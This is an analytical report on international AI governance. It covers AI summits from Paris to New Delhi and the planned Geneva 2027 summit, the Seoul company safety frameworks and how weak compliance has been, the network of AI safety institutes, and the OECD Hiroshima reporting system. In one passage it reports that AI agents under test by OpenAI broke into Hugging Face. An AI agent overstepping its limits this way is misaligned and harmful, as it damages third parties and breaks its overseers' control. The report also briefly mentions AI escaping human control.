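ThePrint counted 58 countries among the signatories, along with the European Union and the African Union, while Climate Action counted 61 countries, probably because some signed later. The United States and Britain refused to sign. The British government said the text was not practical enough about global governance and did not deal properly with the harder questions of national security. The United States explained its refusal less fully, and many observers thought it objected to the language on diversity and inclusion. The Times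 had also reported that American negotiators wanted no mention of existential risk, the environment or the United Nations. The version published by the Prime Minister of Canada mentions the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, so the hosts did not meet all of these reported demands.

The Paris summit also produced some results that people could check. Fatih Birol, the head of the International Energy Agency (IEA), announced that his agency, which already employed energy analysts, would open an observatory on AI's electricity use on 10 April 2025, and it did. A group of founding members launched a platform and incubator for public interest AI, which would support existing projects and help to reduce digital divides, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Paris Summit launches platform to address digital divides*. France, the International Telecommunication Union and the UN Environment Programme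 (UNEP) also started a coalition for environmentally sustainable AI, according to UNEP. Announcing a platform or coalition is easy, so the better test is what its members do over the following years, but the summit series has no procedure for checking this.

### New Delhi

By the time India hosted the summit, the series had become what the Carnegie Endowment (2026) calls a multilateral exercise centred on the real-world impact of AI. *The Big Picture*, by the consultancy The Asia Group, reports that the summit drew more than 20 heads of state, 60 ministers and over 500,000 visitors across five days.

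India organised the agenda around seven themes, which it called chakras. The declaration has a section on each, in which governments mostly "take note of" or "recognize" a voluntary initiative, such as a charter on spreading access to AI resources or a platform for copying successful uses of AI from one region to another. In the section on secure and trusted AI, they call security important and recognise a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practices. The word "voluntary" appears ten times in the text published by the Embassy of India, Belgrade, as *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), while "safety", "risk" and "frontier" do not appear.

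Almost none of this would count as a commitment under the Toronto group's rules, which require precise promises of future action. The closest is a sentence saying that governments will "work to foster shared understanding" of how AI could serve humanity. It promises future action, but too vaguely for anyone to tell when that action is complete.

This probably made the declaration easy to sign. The embassy lists 87 countries, including the United States, Britain, China and Russia, plus the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives a later total of 91 countries and organisations.

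#### The company commitments

The most specific promises at New Delhi came from companies. Under the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, they agreed to publish anonymised, aggregated information about how people use their AI systems (Fortune, 2026). Governments and researchers could use this to study AI's effects on jobs, skills and productivity. The companies also agreed to do more to test how well their systems work in different languages and cultural settings. The signatories included global frontier developers and four Indian organisations, Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani.ai and Soket, according to IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South*.

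Both promises are narrow enough to check, at least roughly. Anyone can see whether a company has published usage figures, or test results for Bengali or Swahili. *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) describes the language commitment as clear, though not binding, and credits it to years of research and advocacy. But companies keep some flexibility over their tools and evaluation methods, as Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* notes. Their results may therefore be hard to compare. A promise to "strengthen" testing is also hard to check unless the company says how much testing it did before.

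Usage reports are poor evidence that the New Delhi summit changed anything, because some companies were already publishing them. Anthropic began a series of reports on how people use its Claude models in February 2025, a year before the summit, and OpenAI released a large study of ChatGPT use that September. Another report from either company would fulfill the commitment, but the company would probably have published it anyway. The language commitment may require more change, since companies have less commercial reason to test their models in languages whose speakers buy few subscriptions.

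Neither promise deals with severe risks, such as AI systems that help make biological weapons or escape human control. Language testing could help a little, because safeguards that work in English can fail in languages the developer has tested less. But a company could keep both promises without checking whether its system was dangerous.

### How the agenda widened

Each host decides what its summit is about and does not need permission from the countries that attended earlier summits. Britain wanted to discuss safety. France wanted to attract investment, so it renamed the meeting an "action" summit. India renamed it an "impact" summit and chose themes that suit a large developing country, such as training workers and making AI affordable.

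The series has no permanent secretariat to remind a new host what previous summits promised. *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (Hickok, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) describes its organisation as ad hoc and found no system for tracking progress from one summit to the next. Hosts have no common process for choosing their successors, and the 2027 host was confirmed only during the New Delhi summit.

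The effect was clearest in Paris. Dennis and colleagues had urged the organisers to make time for progress updates on the safety frameworks, the scientific report and the institute network, which they saw as the core of the earlier summits. But the French hosts had no obligation to continue their predecessors' work, and most of that discussion took place in hotels and side rooms.

The series already lacked a system for tracking promises at Bletchley, when its agenda was still narrow. Even a summit limited to safety would have needed someone to record promises and ask about them later. Broadening the agenda made the problem worse by adding new promises and giving hosts other things to talk about.

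The scientific report shows that a project with its own organisation can survive a poor reception like the one in Paris. Its chair and staff did not depend on the French hosts' interest, and the panel published a second edition in February 2026. The financial summits were somewhat similar, in that specialised bodies kept working after leaders had moved on to other subjects.

### Whether breadth diluted the safety work

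Ó hÉigeartaigh thinks that mixing extreme risks with economic growth, inclusion and present-day harms was a mistake, and warned India not to repeat it. He argues that these subjects are easier to understand separately, and that if they were combined, the people who care about each would get in one another's way and produce weak texts that made little progress on any of them. He argues for a separate process on safety and security, run closely with technical and security experts. The United Nations, the OECD and other forums were already working on the wider subjects when Britain started the series, so those subjects would still have forums if the summits dropped them.

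The GovAI paper, written before the Paris summit, was less certain. It argued that a wider agenda could dilute the work on safety but could also bring in more countries, and it favored keeping safety as the main focus. It noted that no other international forum dealt only with the safety of advanced AI.

The Paris and New Delhi summits support the critics' claim that the agenda moved away from safety. Safety went from almost the whole programme to a side event in about 15 months, and a year later the declaration did not mention it. The evidence for the critics' view of follow-through is weaker. The scientific report continued, and nobody can say whether companies would have published better safety frameworks if Paris had given them more prominence. The declarations were also vague from the start. Bletchley's promise of risk-based policies addressed the right problem, but it would have been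 about as hard to enforce as anything in the New Delhi text.

Defenders of the wider agenda can point to broader African participation. Bletchley had three African signatories, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, while the New Delhi list has twelve, including Ethiopia, Mozambique, Senegal and Tanzania. Hickok and colleagues value New Delhi as the first summit hosted by a country from the "Global Majority", meaning Africa, Asia, Latin America and other regions outside the rich West, and say it moved the discussion towards those countries' needs. For a government whose citizens have patchy internet access, the price of AI services may well be more pressing than how an American company tests its next model.

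India, Brazil and Indonesia had already signed at Bletchley, so the narrow agenda did not keep the larger developing countries away. Dennis and colleagues hoped the wider agenda would bring in emerging AI powers such as India, but it probably mattered more to smaller and poorer countries. It also gave India a summit worth hosting.

It is also unclear how much influence the new participants gained. Hickok and colleagues complain that the summits often resemble trade shows. India opened its summit to the public and put civil-society sessions on the official programme, but charities and researchers had little say in the agenda or the final text and could not attend on the day the prime minister spoke. The most widely shared picture showed him holding hands with technology executives, mostly American. Poorer countries got a declaration about subjects that matter to them, but it does not oblige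 richer countries or companies to give them anything.

Linking access to safety could have strengthened the defenders' case. Countries with frontier developers might have offered cheap access to AI in return for support on safety rules. The New Delhi declaration covers voluntary work on access and on security in separate sections and makes neither conditional on the other.

### The change in American policy

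The agenda changed at about the time President Trump took office, three weeks before the Paris summit. His vice-president, JD Vance, told the summit, "I am not here to talk about AI safety". He criticised countries that wanted heavy regulation and presented the United States as the partner of choice for building AI.

This cannot explain why the agenda first widened. South Korea added innovation and inclusivity in May 2024, while Joe Biden was president. France settled on its five tracks before Trump's inauguration, and Macron had his own reasons to talk about investment.

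American policy better explains what governments were willing to sign. The United States refused the Paris statement but signed the New Delhi one a year later, although India's agenda was at least as broad. The Paris text stressed inclusion and sustainability, while the New Delhi text referred repeatedly to voluntary measures, national sovereignty and innovation. The United States could sign the latter and still reject global governance of AI, as Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had done at the UN in September 2025. Its signature is therefore very weak evidence of whether it would accept obligations.

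The summits' broad agenda and American policy may also have made each other's effects worse. If observers were right that Washington objected to the language on diversity, a statement limited to testing dangerous models would have avoided that dispute. Ó hÉigeartaigh similarly argues that Washington should find a narrow process on the most advanced models less threatening, because it would not require rules across the whole economy. He may be right, but Vance's speech suggests that a summit devoted to safety would have had trouble with the same administration, and nobody has tried one since the speech.

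Britain's refusal to sign the Paris declaration is harder to attribute to American pressure. Britain said the text did too little on security, which is close to what critics of broad mandates argue. But it then signed the New Delhi declaration, which covers severe risks even less. Either Britain had lowered its standards by 2026, or it had wanted to stay close to Washington both times.

The hosts' choices pushed safety off the main agenda, and American opposition then made it much harder to restore, so the effects of the two causes are hard to separate from the record. A narrower mandate might have prevented France from making its choice, but it could not have made the United States want an agreement.

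### Plans for Geneva and the United Arab Emirates

Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust". Fabiola Gianotti, who ran the physics laboratory CERN until 2025, will help shape the summit and recruit participants. The Swiss government's two priorities are using AI for prosperity and making sure that people develop and use it responsibly, according to *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) by BAKOM, the country's communications office. Switzerland has fewer priorities than France or India had, but "innovation" and "trust" could still cover nearly everything.

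Rediff's *Switzerland To Lead Global AI Governance Discussions In 2027* (2026) reports that Swiss officials also want to establish "stable and effective processes" for global talks on AI governance. Such processes could address the series' lack of continuity more directly than another change of theme. Blick's *Albert Rösti pocht weiter auf minimale KI-Regulierungen* (2026) reports that Albert Rösti, the minister responsible, wants a joint declaration that governments would develop further at the following summit. Two consecutive hosts would then work on the same text.

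The plans are modest in other respects. The budget is six million Swiss francs, which is small for these summits, and Rösti wants companies to write most of the rules. Swissinfo's *Schweiz soll Risiken bei KI-Gipfel 2027 in Genf ins Zentrum stellen* reported in October 2026 that Switzerland is mainly inviting the ministers responsible for AI instead of heads of government. Ministers may know the subject better and have more time. But after the leaders' summits on nuclear security ended, officials found it harder to keep the work moving, and the same could happen with AI.

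Swiss members of parliament are trying to make the Geneva summit more ambitious about severe risks. In October, members from all six parliamentary groups submitted motions asking the government to work there for internationally agreed minimum standards on the extreme risks of the most capable models. They also asked it to support an international network for shared safety standards, independent evaluation and verification. In November the government said it was ready to accept the motions, without explaining why, according to cash.ch's *Bundesrat nimmt Forderung nach Führung bei KI-Sicherheit an*. The National Council, the lower house, had yet to vote on them.

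The government rejected a separate motion that would have gone further. Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026) reported on 13 November that Linda de Ventura, a Social Democrat, and 14 colleagues wanted Switzerland to use the summit to begin work on a binding treaty to control severe risks. The government said it shared part of the concern. Its two answers suggest that it is willing to argue for standards but does not want to be responsible for starting treaty negotiations.

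Gerhard Andrey, a Green member who backed the successful request, thinks the government has become keener since the summer. In a 25 November column for Inside IT's *Parldigi direkt*, he calls for an international basis for handling extreme risks and for independent testing, because developers still mostly check their own models. He wants Geneva to do for critical AI systems what Basel does for big banks. However, the Basel Committee is a standing group of regulators, so the comparison would hold only if a two-day summit created something similar.

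Preparations so far cover the wider agenda too. Indian and Swiss officials and researchers met at a pre-summit event in Bengaluru on 1 December. They discussed data sharing, access to computing and energy-efficient data centres, according to Business News This Week's *India and Switzerland Explore Partnership to Build*.

The United Arab Emirates is due to host in 2028. Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that Guy Parmelin, the Swiss president, named it as the next host when he announced the Geneva summit. Hickok and colleagues still described the Emirati role as unconfirmed in March 2026, but by September the Swiss were planning the joint declaration on the assumption that the Emirates would host.

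## Two promises made in Seoul: company safety frameworks and a network of institutes

Switzerland's wish to let companies write most of the rules has a precedent in the same series of summits. In Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to write safety frameworks for their own frontier systems. Ten of them had published one by March 2025, but no government was responsible for checking whether they followed it. Ten countries and the European Union also agreed in Seoul that their AI safety institutes, the government teams that test such systems, should work together. This promise was much vaguer than the companies' promise, but the institutes had run three joint tests by mid-2025.

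### What the companies promised

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which AGORA reproduces, gave each company until the Paris summit in February 2025 to publish its framework. This had to deal with severe risks and cover four steps:

1. The company sets thresholds, the points at which a risk would be intolerable unless the company reduced it. It explains how it chose them and gives examples.
2. It assesses its models against the thresholds before releasing them and, "as appropriate", before and during training.
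3. It describes its safeguards, such as changing how a model behaves or protecting the model's weights, the numbers that a thief would need to run a copy.
4. It explains what it will do if a model reaches a threshold. If no safeguard can bring the risk back down, it does not develop or deploy the model at all.

Suppose a company decides that its model must never give a novice serious help in making a dangerous virus. Tests show that a new model can give such help, so the company trains it to refuse these requests and tests it again. If testers can still get around the refusals, the company has to withhold the model, even if a competitor is about to release a similar one.

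The fourth step could therefore cost a company a lot of money, which makes it deeper than most promises at AI summits. The commitments also name who must act and set a deadline, but they assign nobody to check the frameworks and set no penalty for breaking the promise. Companies set their own thresholds and decide whether a model has crossed one. They must explain "how, if at all" outsiders take part in this, so a company that involves no outsiders can comply by saying so.

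Companies can also withhold details from the public for security or commercial reasons, though they should share more with their home governments. And they can change their approach later if they publish their reasons.

### How many companies published a framework

The organisers of the Paris summit did not review the frameworks, and the best-known count came from a watchdog.

The Midas Project (2025), an American non-profit, compared what each of the sixteen companies had published by 10 February 2025 with the components of the promise and graded the quality of the policies. Ten companies, including Meta, xAI and Mistral AI, had missed at least one component. The thresholds were vague and incomplete at every company. Anthropic got the highest grade, a B−, and six companies got an F. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) summarises the results as six companies fully meeting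 the commitments, four partly meeting them and six falling short.

On the Toronto group's scale, six scores of +1, four of 0 and six of −1 average zero, or 50%. Every G20 summit has scored at least 60%, so this narrow promise did worse than the G20's mix of promises on about 20 subjects. However, the companies had only about nine months, and most G20 promises require less than a published plan for when to stop.

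The ten companies that published something include most of the leading developers. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, an American non-profit that tests frontier models, leaves out six of the original signatories: IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi and China's Zhipu.ai. Some of these may have felt they had no frontier model to write about. The Chinese company DeepSeek, whose models had startled American competitors a few weeks before the deadline, was not among the sixteen signatories.

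The number of frameworks then stopped growing. By the time METR wrote *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, four more companies had joined the commitments and twelve companies had published policies. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) still covered twelve. It scored each framework against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that copied the best part of every existing framework would have scored only 52%.

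These low marks partly reflect a demanding standard, since nobody in Seoul promised to manage AI the way engineers manage a reactor. But the Midas Project, which judged companies against the Seoul commitments themselves, also found the thresholds too vague. Under the commitments, it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", so companies that set vague thresholds have not done what they promised.

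An earlier set of promises had similar results. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues scored sixteen companies on eight commitments that the Biden administration had obtained in 2023. The average was 52%, with OpenAI highest at 83%. The average for protecting model weights, which the Seoul commitments also cover, was only 17%. The scores reflect only what companies had disclosed, and a company may have good reasons not to describe its defences.

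### Whether companies follow their frameworks

Counting frameworks shows only whether companies wrote a policy, which is the easier part of the promise. *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, a 2024 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, welcomed the promise but complained that people paid almost no attention to what such policies contained or whether companies followed them.

There is some evidence that frameworks change what companies do. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger security and extra filters because it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold in its framework for help with biological weapons. These measures cost money and inconvenienced some users. Still, Anthropic itself ran the assessment, drew the conclusion and chose the remedy.

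Other companies have been slower to disclose what the commitments require. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published the first safety information about the model roughly three weeks later. That August, 60 British politicians accused Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul promise. Google replied that it was keeping its public commitments. The commitments set no deadline for publishing safety information, so both positions were arguable, and nobody had the authority to settle the dispute.

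#### Escape clauses and revisions

Several frameworks also contain conditions that the Seoul text does not. Meta promised to protect its riskiest models from theft only as far as was "technically feasible and commercially practicable". Google said in February 2025 that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. In April 2025 OpenAI added that it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

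Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it weakened its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under its new policy, it would pause only if it also had a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The company also promised regular reports on risk and a public plan for improving safety.

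The argument for this change is that a pause by one careful company achieves little if less careful ones carry on. That may be right, but the Seoul promise had no exception for competition. A promise to stop matters most when a company has rivals, because without them it could pause and lose little.

Whether Anthropic broke the promise depends on the clause that lets companies revise their approach. Anthropic published its reasons, as the clause requires. But the clause covers changes in how a company meets the commitments. It is hard to read as permission to drop one, and the commitment not to develop or deploy is the most important. A count of published frameworks would still put Anthropic among the companies that complied.

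The public may not find out about a lapse until something goes wrong. OpenAI had published a safety framework before the companies met in Seoul, but in July 2026, AI agents it was testing broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months earlier. According to company emails that the newspaper had seen, executives had called for faster testing, which went ahead without suitable security checks.

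### The White House and Dumfries House pledges

Two months after the attack, the companies made a new set of promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". All of them except Nvidia had been among the original sixteen in Seoul. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes the text at length, which makes a comparison possible:

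| | Seoul, 2024 | White House, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 16 companies from North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia, later 20 | Six American companies |
| Thresholds | Each company sets and explains its own | None |
| If a risk is too high | Do not develop or deploy the model | Fix any problems found |
| Internal checks | Assign roles and resources | A team to check that controls work, and an independent board committee to oversee it |
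| External checks | Explain whether outsiders take part | Hire an independent auditor or evaluator |
| Who receives the results | The public, with exceptions, and home governments | The board committee |

The new commitment is stronger than the Seoul promise on auditing, which was the weakest part of that promise, but weaker on almost everything an auditor would need. A company has to monitor its models' abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, but it does not have to decide in advance how much ability is too much. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the companies have no common auditor and no agreed way of testing. An auditor could therefore confirm that a company's controls work as the company intended without judging whether the company should have built the model.

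The Trump administration is following up more actively than anyone did after Seoul. In October a government task force set up a working group on the commitment, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Officials met the companies on 3 December, and they agreed that each company would form its internal team and hire an auditor by 31 December 2026, and have minimum standards for its controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

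In *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, LaCasse describes these deadlines as binding but notes that nobody knows what will happen to a company that misses one. The White House said only that companies would "aim" to have the board committees meet by the end of January. Clayton has said that the Justice Department or the Federal Trade Commission would deal with wrongdoing, but missing a voluntary deadline may not be illegal. CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* reports that the task force was set up in mid-October for 120 days, so it will expire about two weeks after the last deadline unless the administration extends it.

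The White House commitment does not repeat or cancel the Seoul promise. In practice it may well replace that promise for the American companies, because their own government is asking about it and nobody is asking about the Seoul promise. It does not cover the Asian, European and Middle Eastern companies.

Some of the same companies helped draft the Dumfries House Principles, which King Charles presented at Buckingham Palace on 4 December 2026. The principles came out of a meeting he held in Scotland in September and confidential talks run by the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity. The ten principles state, among other things, that prudence at the frontier is common sense and that humans must remain accountable when the stakes are highest. They are not meant to prescribe a regulatory system, according to IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026). They have no deadlines,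 and few would count as commitments under the Toronto group's rules.

One passage in the principles does address when to stop. Absolute limits on biological weapons, self-replicating AI and attacks on critical systems "will require" an international agreement, according to Infobae's *Google, Nvidia, OpenAI y Anthropic acordaron con el rey Carlos III* (2026). In Seoul, companies had promised to set such limits themselves by February 2025. Some now have thresholds for biological weapons, but the principles leave firm limits to governments. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, hopes that leaders will ratify a global agreement on AI at the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027, according to Associated Press' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles*. If he succeeds, this narrow safety question could end up with the G20, a forum with a very broad mandate.

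Legislation now covers part of what companies promised in Seoul. Since January 2026, a California law has required large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million for a violation. The European Union's 2025 code of practice also asks developers of the most capable models for a framework, and its signatories include IBM and Mistral AI, which had both missed the Seoul deadline. Both measures make someone responsible for checking compliance, which the companies' promise did not, but neither bans a company from releasing a model that crosses its risk threshold.

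### How the institute network began

The governments' promise in Seoul was far less precise than the companies'. In the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), leaders "affirm the importance of international coordination and collaboration" on the subject. The signatories were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Britain, the United States and the European Union.

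Some of them already had an institute to do the work. Britain and the United States had announced theirs at the time of the Bletchley summit, and Japan, South Korea and Canada had plans for their own by the Seoul summit, as CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit* recounts. The European Union planned to use the office that enforces its AI law.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes held its first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024, with the United States as chair. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain, the United States and the European Union. Kenya had not signed in Seoul. Germany and Italy had, but they did not join separately.

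Each member pays for its own institute, and budgets vary widely. Britain's institute has had about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. The American institute started with up to $10 million from Congress, and Canada set aside C$50 million over five years for its own. At the San Francisco meeting, governments and foundations announced more than $11 million for research on AI-generated content, but the network has no comparable shared budget for testing.

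### What the joint tests found

The institutes ran three joint exercises in which they tested the same systems and compared their methods:

| Exercise | Systems | What the institutes tested | Main lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, 2024 | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | General knowledge, use of several languages, and whether the model invented facts when answering from a supplied text | Small differences in method can change the result |
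| Second, 2025 | Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 | Whether safeguards held in ten languages, with over 6,000 translated prompts on subjects such as crime and privacy | Safeguards varied by language and type of harm, and automated grading needed human checks |
| Third, 2025 | A mix of open and closed models | Whether AI agents would leak sensitive information, assist with fraud or carry out cyberattacks | Testers had not yet settled how to measure agents reliably |

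These findings are modest, but they matter for any future agreement. If two governments test the same model and get different answers because one worded its prompts differently, they cannot use the results to decide whether a developer has broken a rule. The second exercise also supported the case for the language promise that companies later made in New Delhi.

The exercises were not meant to judge whether any model was safe. In the third, the institutes said they were mainly studying the method of testing. Anyone could already download the models used in the first two, so the results could not have affected the decision to release them.

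The most important tests took place outside the network. At Bletchley, four leading developers had agreed to let governments test their models before release. By late April 2024, three had yet to give Britain's institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. Later that year, the British and American institutes tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release, under agreements with the companies that did not include the network's other members.

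### Changes of policy and of name

The network soon lost the political support it had started with. In February 2025 Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute and said it would concentrate on crime and national security, not bias or free speech. In June the Trump administration renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its new tasks included protecting American companies from burdensome foreign regulation, which some other members of the network were introducing.

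American involvement seems to have weakened. The United States helped lead the first joint exercise but was not listed as a participant in the third, though it stayed in the network. In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became its coordinator.

The narrow technical task probably made this possible. Governments need reliable tests whether they want to regulate strictly, sell their companies' models abroad, or find weaknesses in a rival's models. The members could drop the word "safety" and carry on with much the same work. The Trump administration would have been much less likely to stay in a network whose purpose was to regulate developers.

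But another promise from the same summit suggests that the network's narrow scope was not its only advantage. In Seoul, 27 countries also agreed to work on shared thresholds for severe risks, such as the point at which a model gives too much help with biological or chemical weapons. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* presented this as the first agreement of its kind. The subject was at least as narrow as the network's, yet the Paris statement contained no such thresholds, and the Dumfries House Principles still left absolute limits for governments to agree in the future.

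The two promises differed in who had to do the work and what the work required. Institutes with their own staff and money could start joint tests without a decision from leaders. Shared thresholds required governments to agree on when a company should stop, and no organisation was responsible for getting them to agree. Either difference, unlike the promises' scope, could explain why one promise went further than the other.

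### What the network cannot do

The network cannot make a company hand over a model or delay a release. It also does not check whether companies follow their Seoul frameworks, although its members have more of the skills needed to do so than any other group of governments. An institute that publicly criticised a developer might lose the voluntary access its best work depends on.

The network's members use their results for their own purposes. In September 2025 the American centre published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models that found them less capable and less secure than American ones. The tests may well have been sound, but the administration presented the findings as a reason to choose American AI. Other countries are likely to be more suspicious of an evaluation when the government that produced it is also promoting the competing models.

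China is not a member of the network. Around the time of the Paris summit, it presented its own network of research organisations as a counterpart. The international network's institutes can download and test the many Chinese models that developers release openly, but they have no arrangement to see them before release. Zhipu.ai, the only Chinese company among the original sixteen in Seoul, was one of the six that had published no framework by the deadline.

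## The G7 Hiroshima Process and the Global Partnership on AI: follow-through handed to the OECD

No organisation was responsible for collecting the safety frameworks that companies promised in Seoul. The G7 gave the OECD that job for a similar set of promises, and the OECD has run a public reporting system since February 2025. The OECD also absorbed the Global Partnership on AI, which France and Canada had started. Both efforts have continued, but companies can ignore the reporting system without consequence. When G7 leaders discussed frontier AI at Évian in June 2026, they gave most of the follow-up to finance officials.

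### The Global Partnership on AI

In 2018 Emmanuel Macron and Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister, proposed an international panel on AI modeled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews climate science for governments. The first Trump administration held back because it feared the panel would slow down American companies. It joined in May 2020, partly to counter China, and the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) started the next month with 14 countries and the European Union.

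By then the plan had changed, and GPAI mostly ran its own projects instead of reviewing other people's research. Experts from universities, companies, trade unions and charities worked in groups on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation. They studied, for example, how AI could help with climate change and how people could pool control of their data. None of the groups focused specifically on the most capable systems.

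GPAI had a small secretariat at the OECD in Paris, and research centres in Montreal and Paris supported its experts. Canada, Quebec and France paid for these centres, so much of the work depended on the founders staying interested.

It is hard to show that governments used GPAI's reports. One of the more likely cases is a 2023 proposal that companies should not release a generative AI model without a reliable way to detect what it produces. The EU's AI Act, which negotiators agreed that December, requires providers to mark AI-generated content so that software can recognise it. But many others were also calling for watermarks at the time, so it is unclear how much GPAI influenced the requirement.

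#### Why it merged with the OECD's AI work

The OECD had adopted AI principles in May 2019, a year before GPAI started, and had opened an observatory of national AI policies. Both organisations then studied trustworthy AI, data and jobs. By 2024 GPAI had 28 member countries plus the European Union, and 22 of the 28 also belonged to the OECD. A ministry could easily end up sending people to two sets of meetings about the same subject.

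In July 2024, at a meeting in New Delhi, the members of the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) and the OECD agreed to combine their AI work under the GPAI name. The merged partnership had 44 countries, the OECD's 38 members and six others (Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore), all on equal terms.

The merger gave GPAI access to a larger permanent staff, the OECD's data and a single programme of work. The OECD says this programme includes data on computing capacity and investment, analysis of AI agents, a catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, and a study of AI in farming. It also includes a common format for reporting AI incidents. At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, the OECD's secretary-general, Mathias Cormann, named incident reporting among the most important things to build for frontier safety, according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI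 Safety Coordination* (2026).

Countries outside the OECD may have lost some influence. Their share of the partnership fell from six of 28 countries to six of 44, and they have no vote on the OECD's overall budget or management. Senegal was the only African member. The OECD is trying to reach more countries by writing a policy toolkit with some outside the partnership, but this gives them no say over the rest of the programme.

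The experts' independence was also at risk. OECD committees usually decide by consensus, which gives governments more chances to tone down an awkward finding or drop an awkward subject. Outsiders would have trouble detecting this because they would see only the published reports.

### The Hiroshima code and its questionnaire

G7 leaders started the Hiroshima AI Process at their May 2023 summit in Japan. That October they published a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. Its 11 actions include looking for risks before and after release, publishing what a system can and cannot do, sharing information about incidents, protecting systems from theft, and labelling AI-generated content. Unlike the Seoul commitments, the code does not require a company to decide in advance which test results would lead it to stop developing or deploying a system.

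At first nobody was responsible for checking whether companies followed the code. In 2024, under Italy's presidency, the G7 asked the OECD to develop ways to monitor "voluntary application and implementation", as the *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process* (2024) explains. The OECD tested a questionnaire in mid-2024 and launched it on 7 February 2025.

The questions follow the code's 11 actions. A company describes, for instance, how it identifies risks, secures its systems, handles incidents and funds safety research. The OECD publishes the answers in full, names the company and invites it to update them every year. The OECD does not endorse or certify a company by listing it, as CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation* points out.

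#### Who has reported

| Date | What was counted | Organisations |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Companies named as having promised a report | 13 |
| April 2025 | First reports published | 19 |
| Whole first round | Reports received | 25 |
| May 2026 | Organisations promising a report under version 2.0 | 56 |
| 2 October 2026 | Version 2.0 reports published | 31 |

Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* names the 13 early volunteers, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The total of 25 comes from the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. The latest figure comes from 春夏冬's 2026 article *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢*, which is based on Japanese government documents.

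At most 55% of the organisations that promised in May to report had done so a month after the OECD's suggested date of 1 September. The share was lower if any of the 31 reports came from other organisations. It may rise, because organisations can report at any time.

The figure of 56 also makes the system look newer and more focused on frontier AI than it is. Google, OpenAI and Amazon had already promised reports in February 2025, and Google and OpenAI had submitted theirs in the first round. Yet Tunisie Focus' *Le groupe du G7 adopte une déclaration commune*, relaying *Le Monde*, lists all three among 56 new participants.

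Many of the others are far from the frontier of AI development. Clubic's *Ce que les sept grandes puissances numériques ont décidé à Paris* (2026) describes how France used its G7 presidency to recruit French companies. The OECD's list (2026) includes the Paris transport operator RATP, the fashion retailer Zalando and a preparatory school. Meta and Anthropic are absent, although Anthropic had reported in the first round.

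The OECD wanted this wider participation, so it designed version 2.0 partly for small businesses and opened it to organisations that only build applications or use AI. Their reports may help other small businesses, but governments cannot learn from a retailer's report whether a new model could help someone make a virus. The number of reports can therefore grow while information about frontier systems stays the same or shrinks.

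#### What the answers are worth

The OECD analysed the first round in September 2025 and concluded that leading developers were taking significant steps to make their systems more secure, according to Zawya's *OECD report finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers* (2025). The analysis is a useful summary of what companies say they do, but the companies wrote the answers themselves, and the OECD had designed the questionnaire and wanted more companies to take part.

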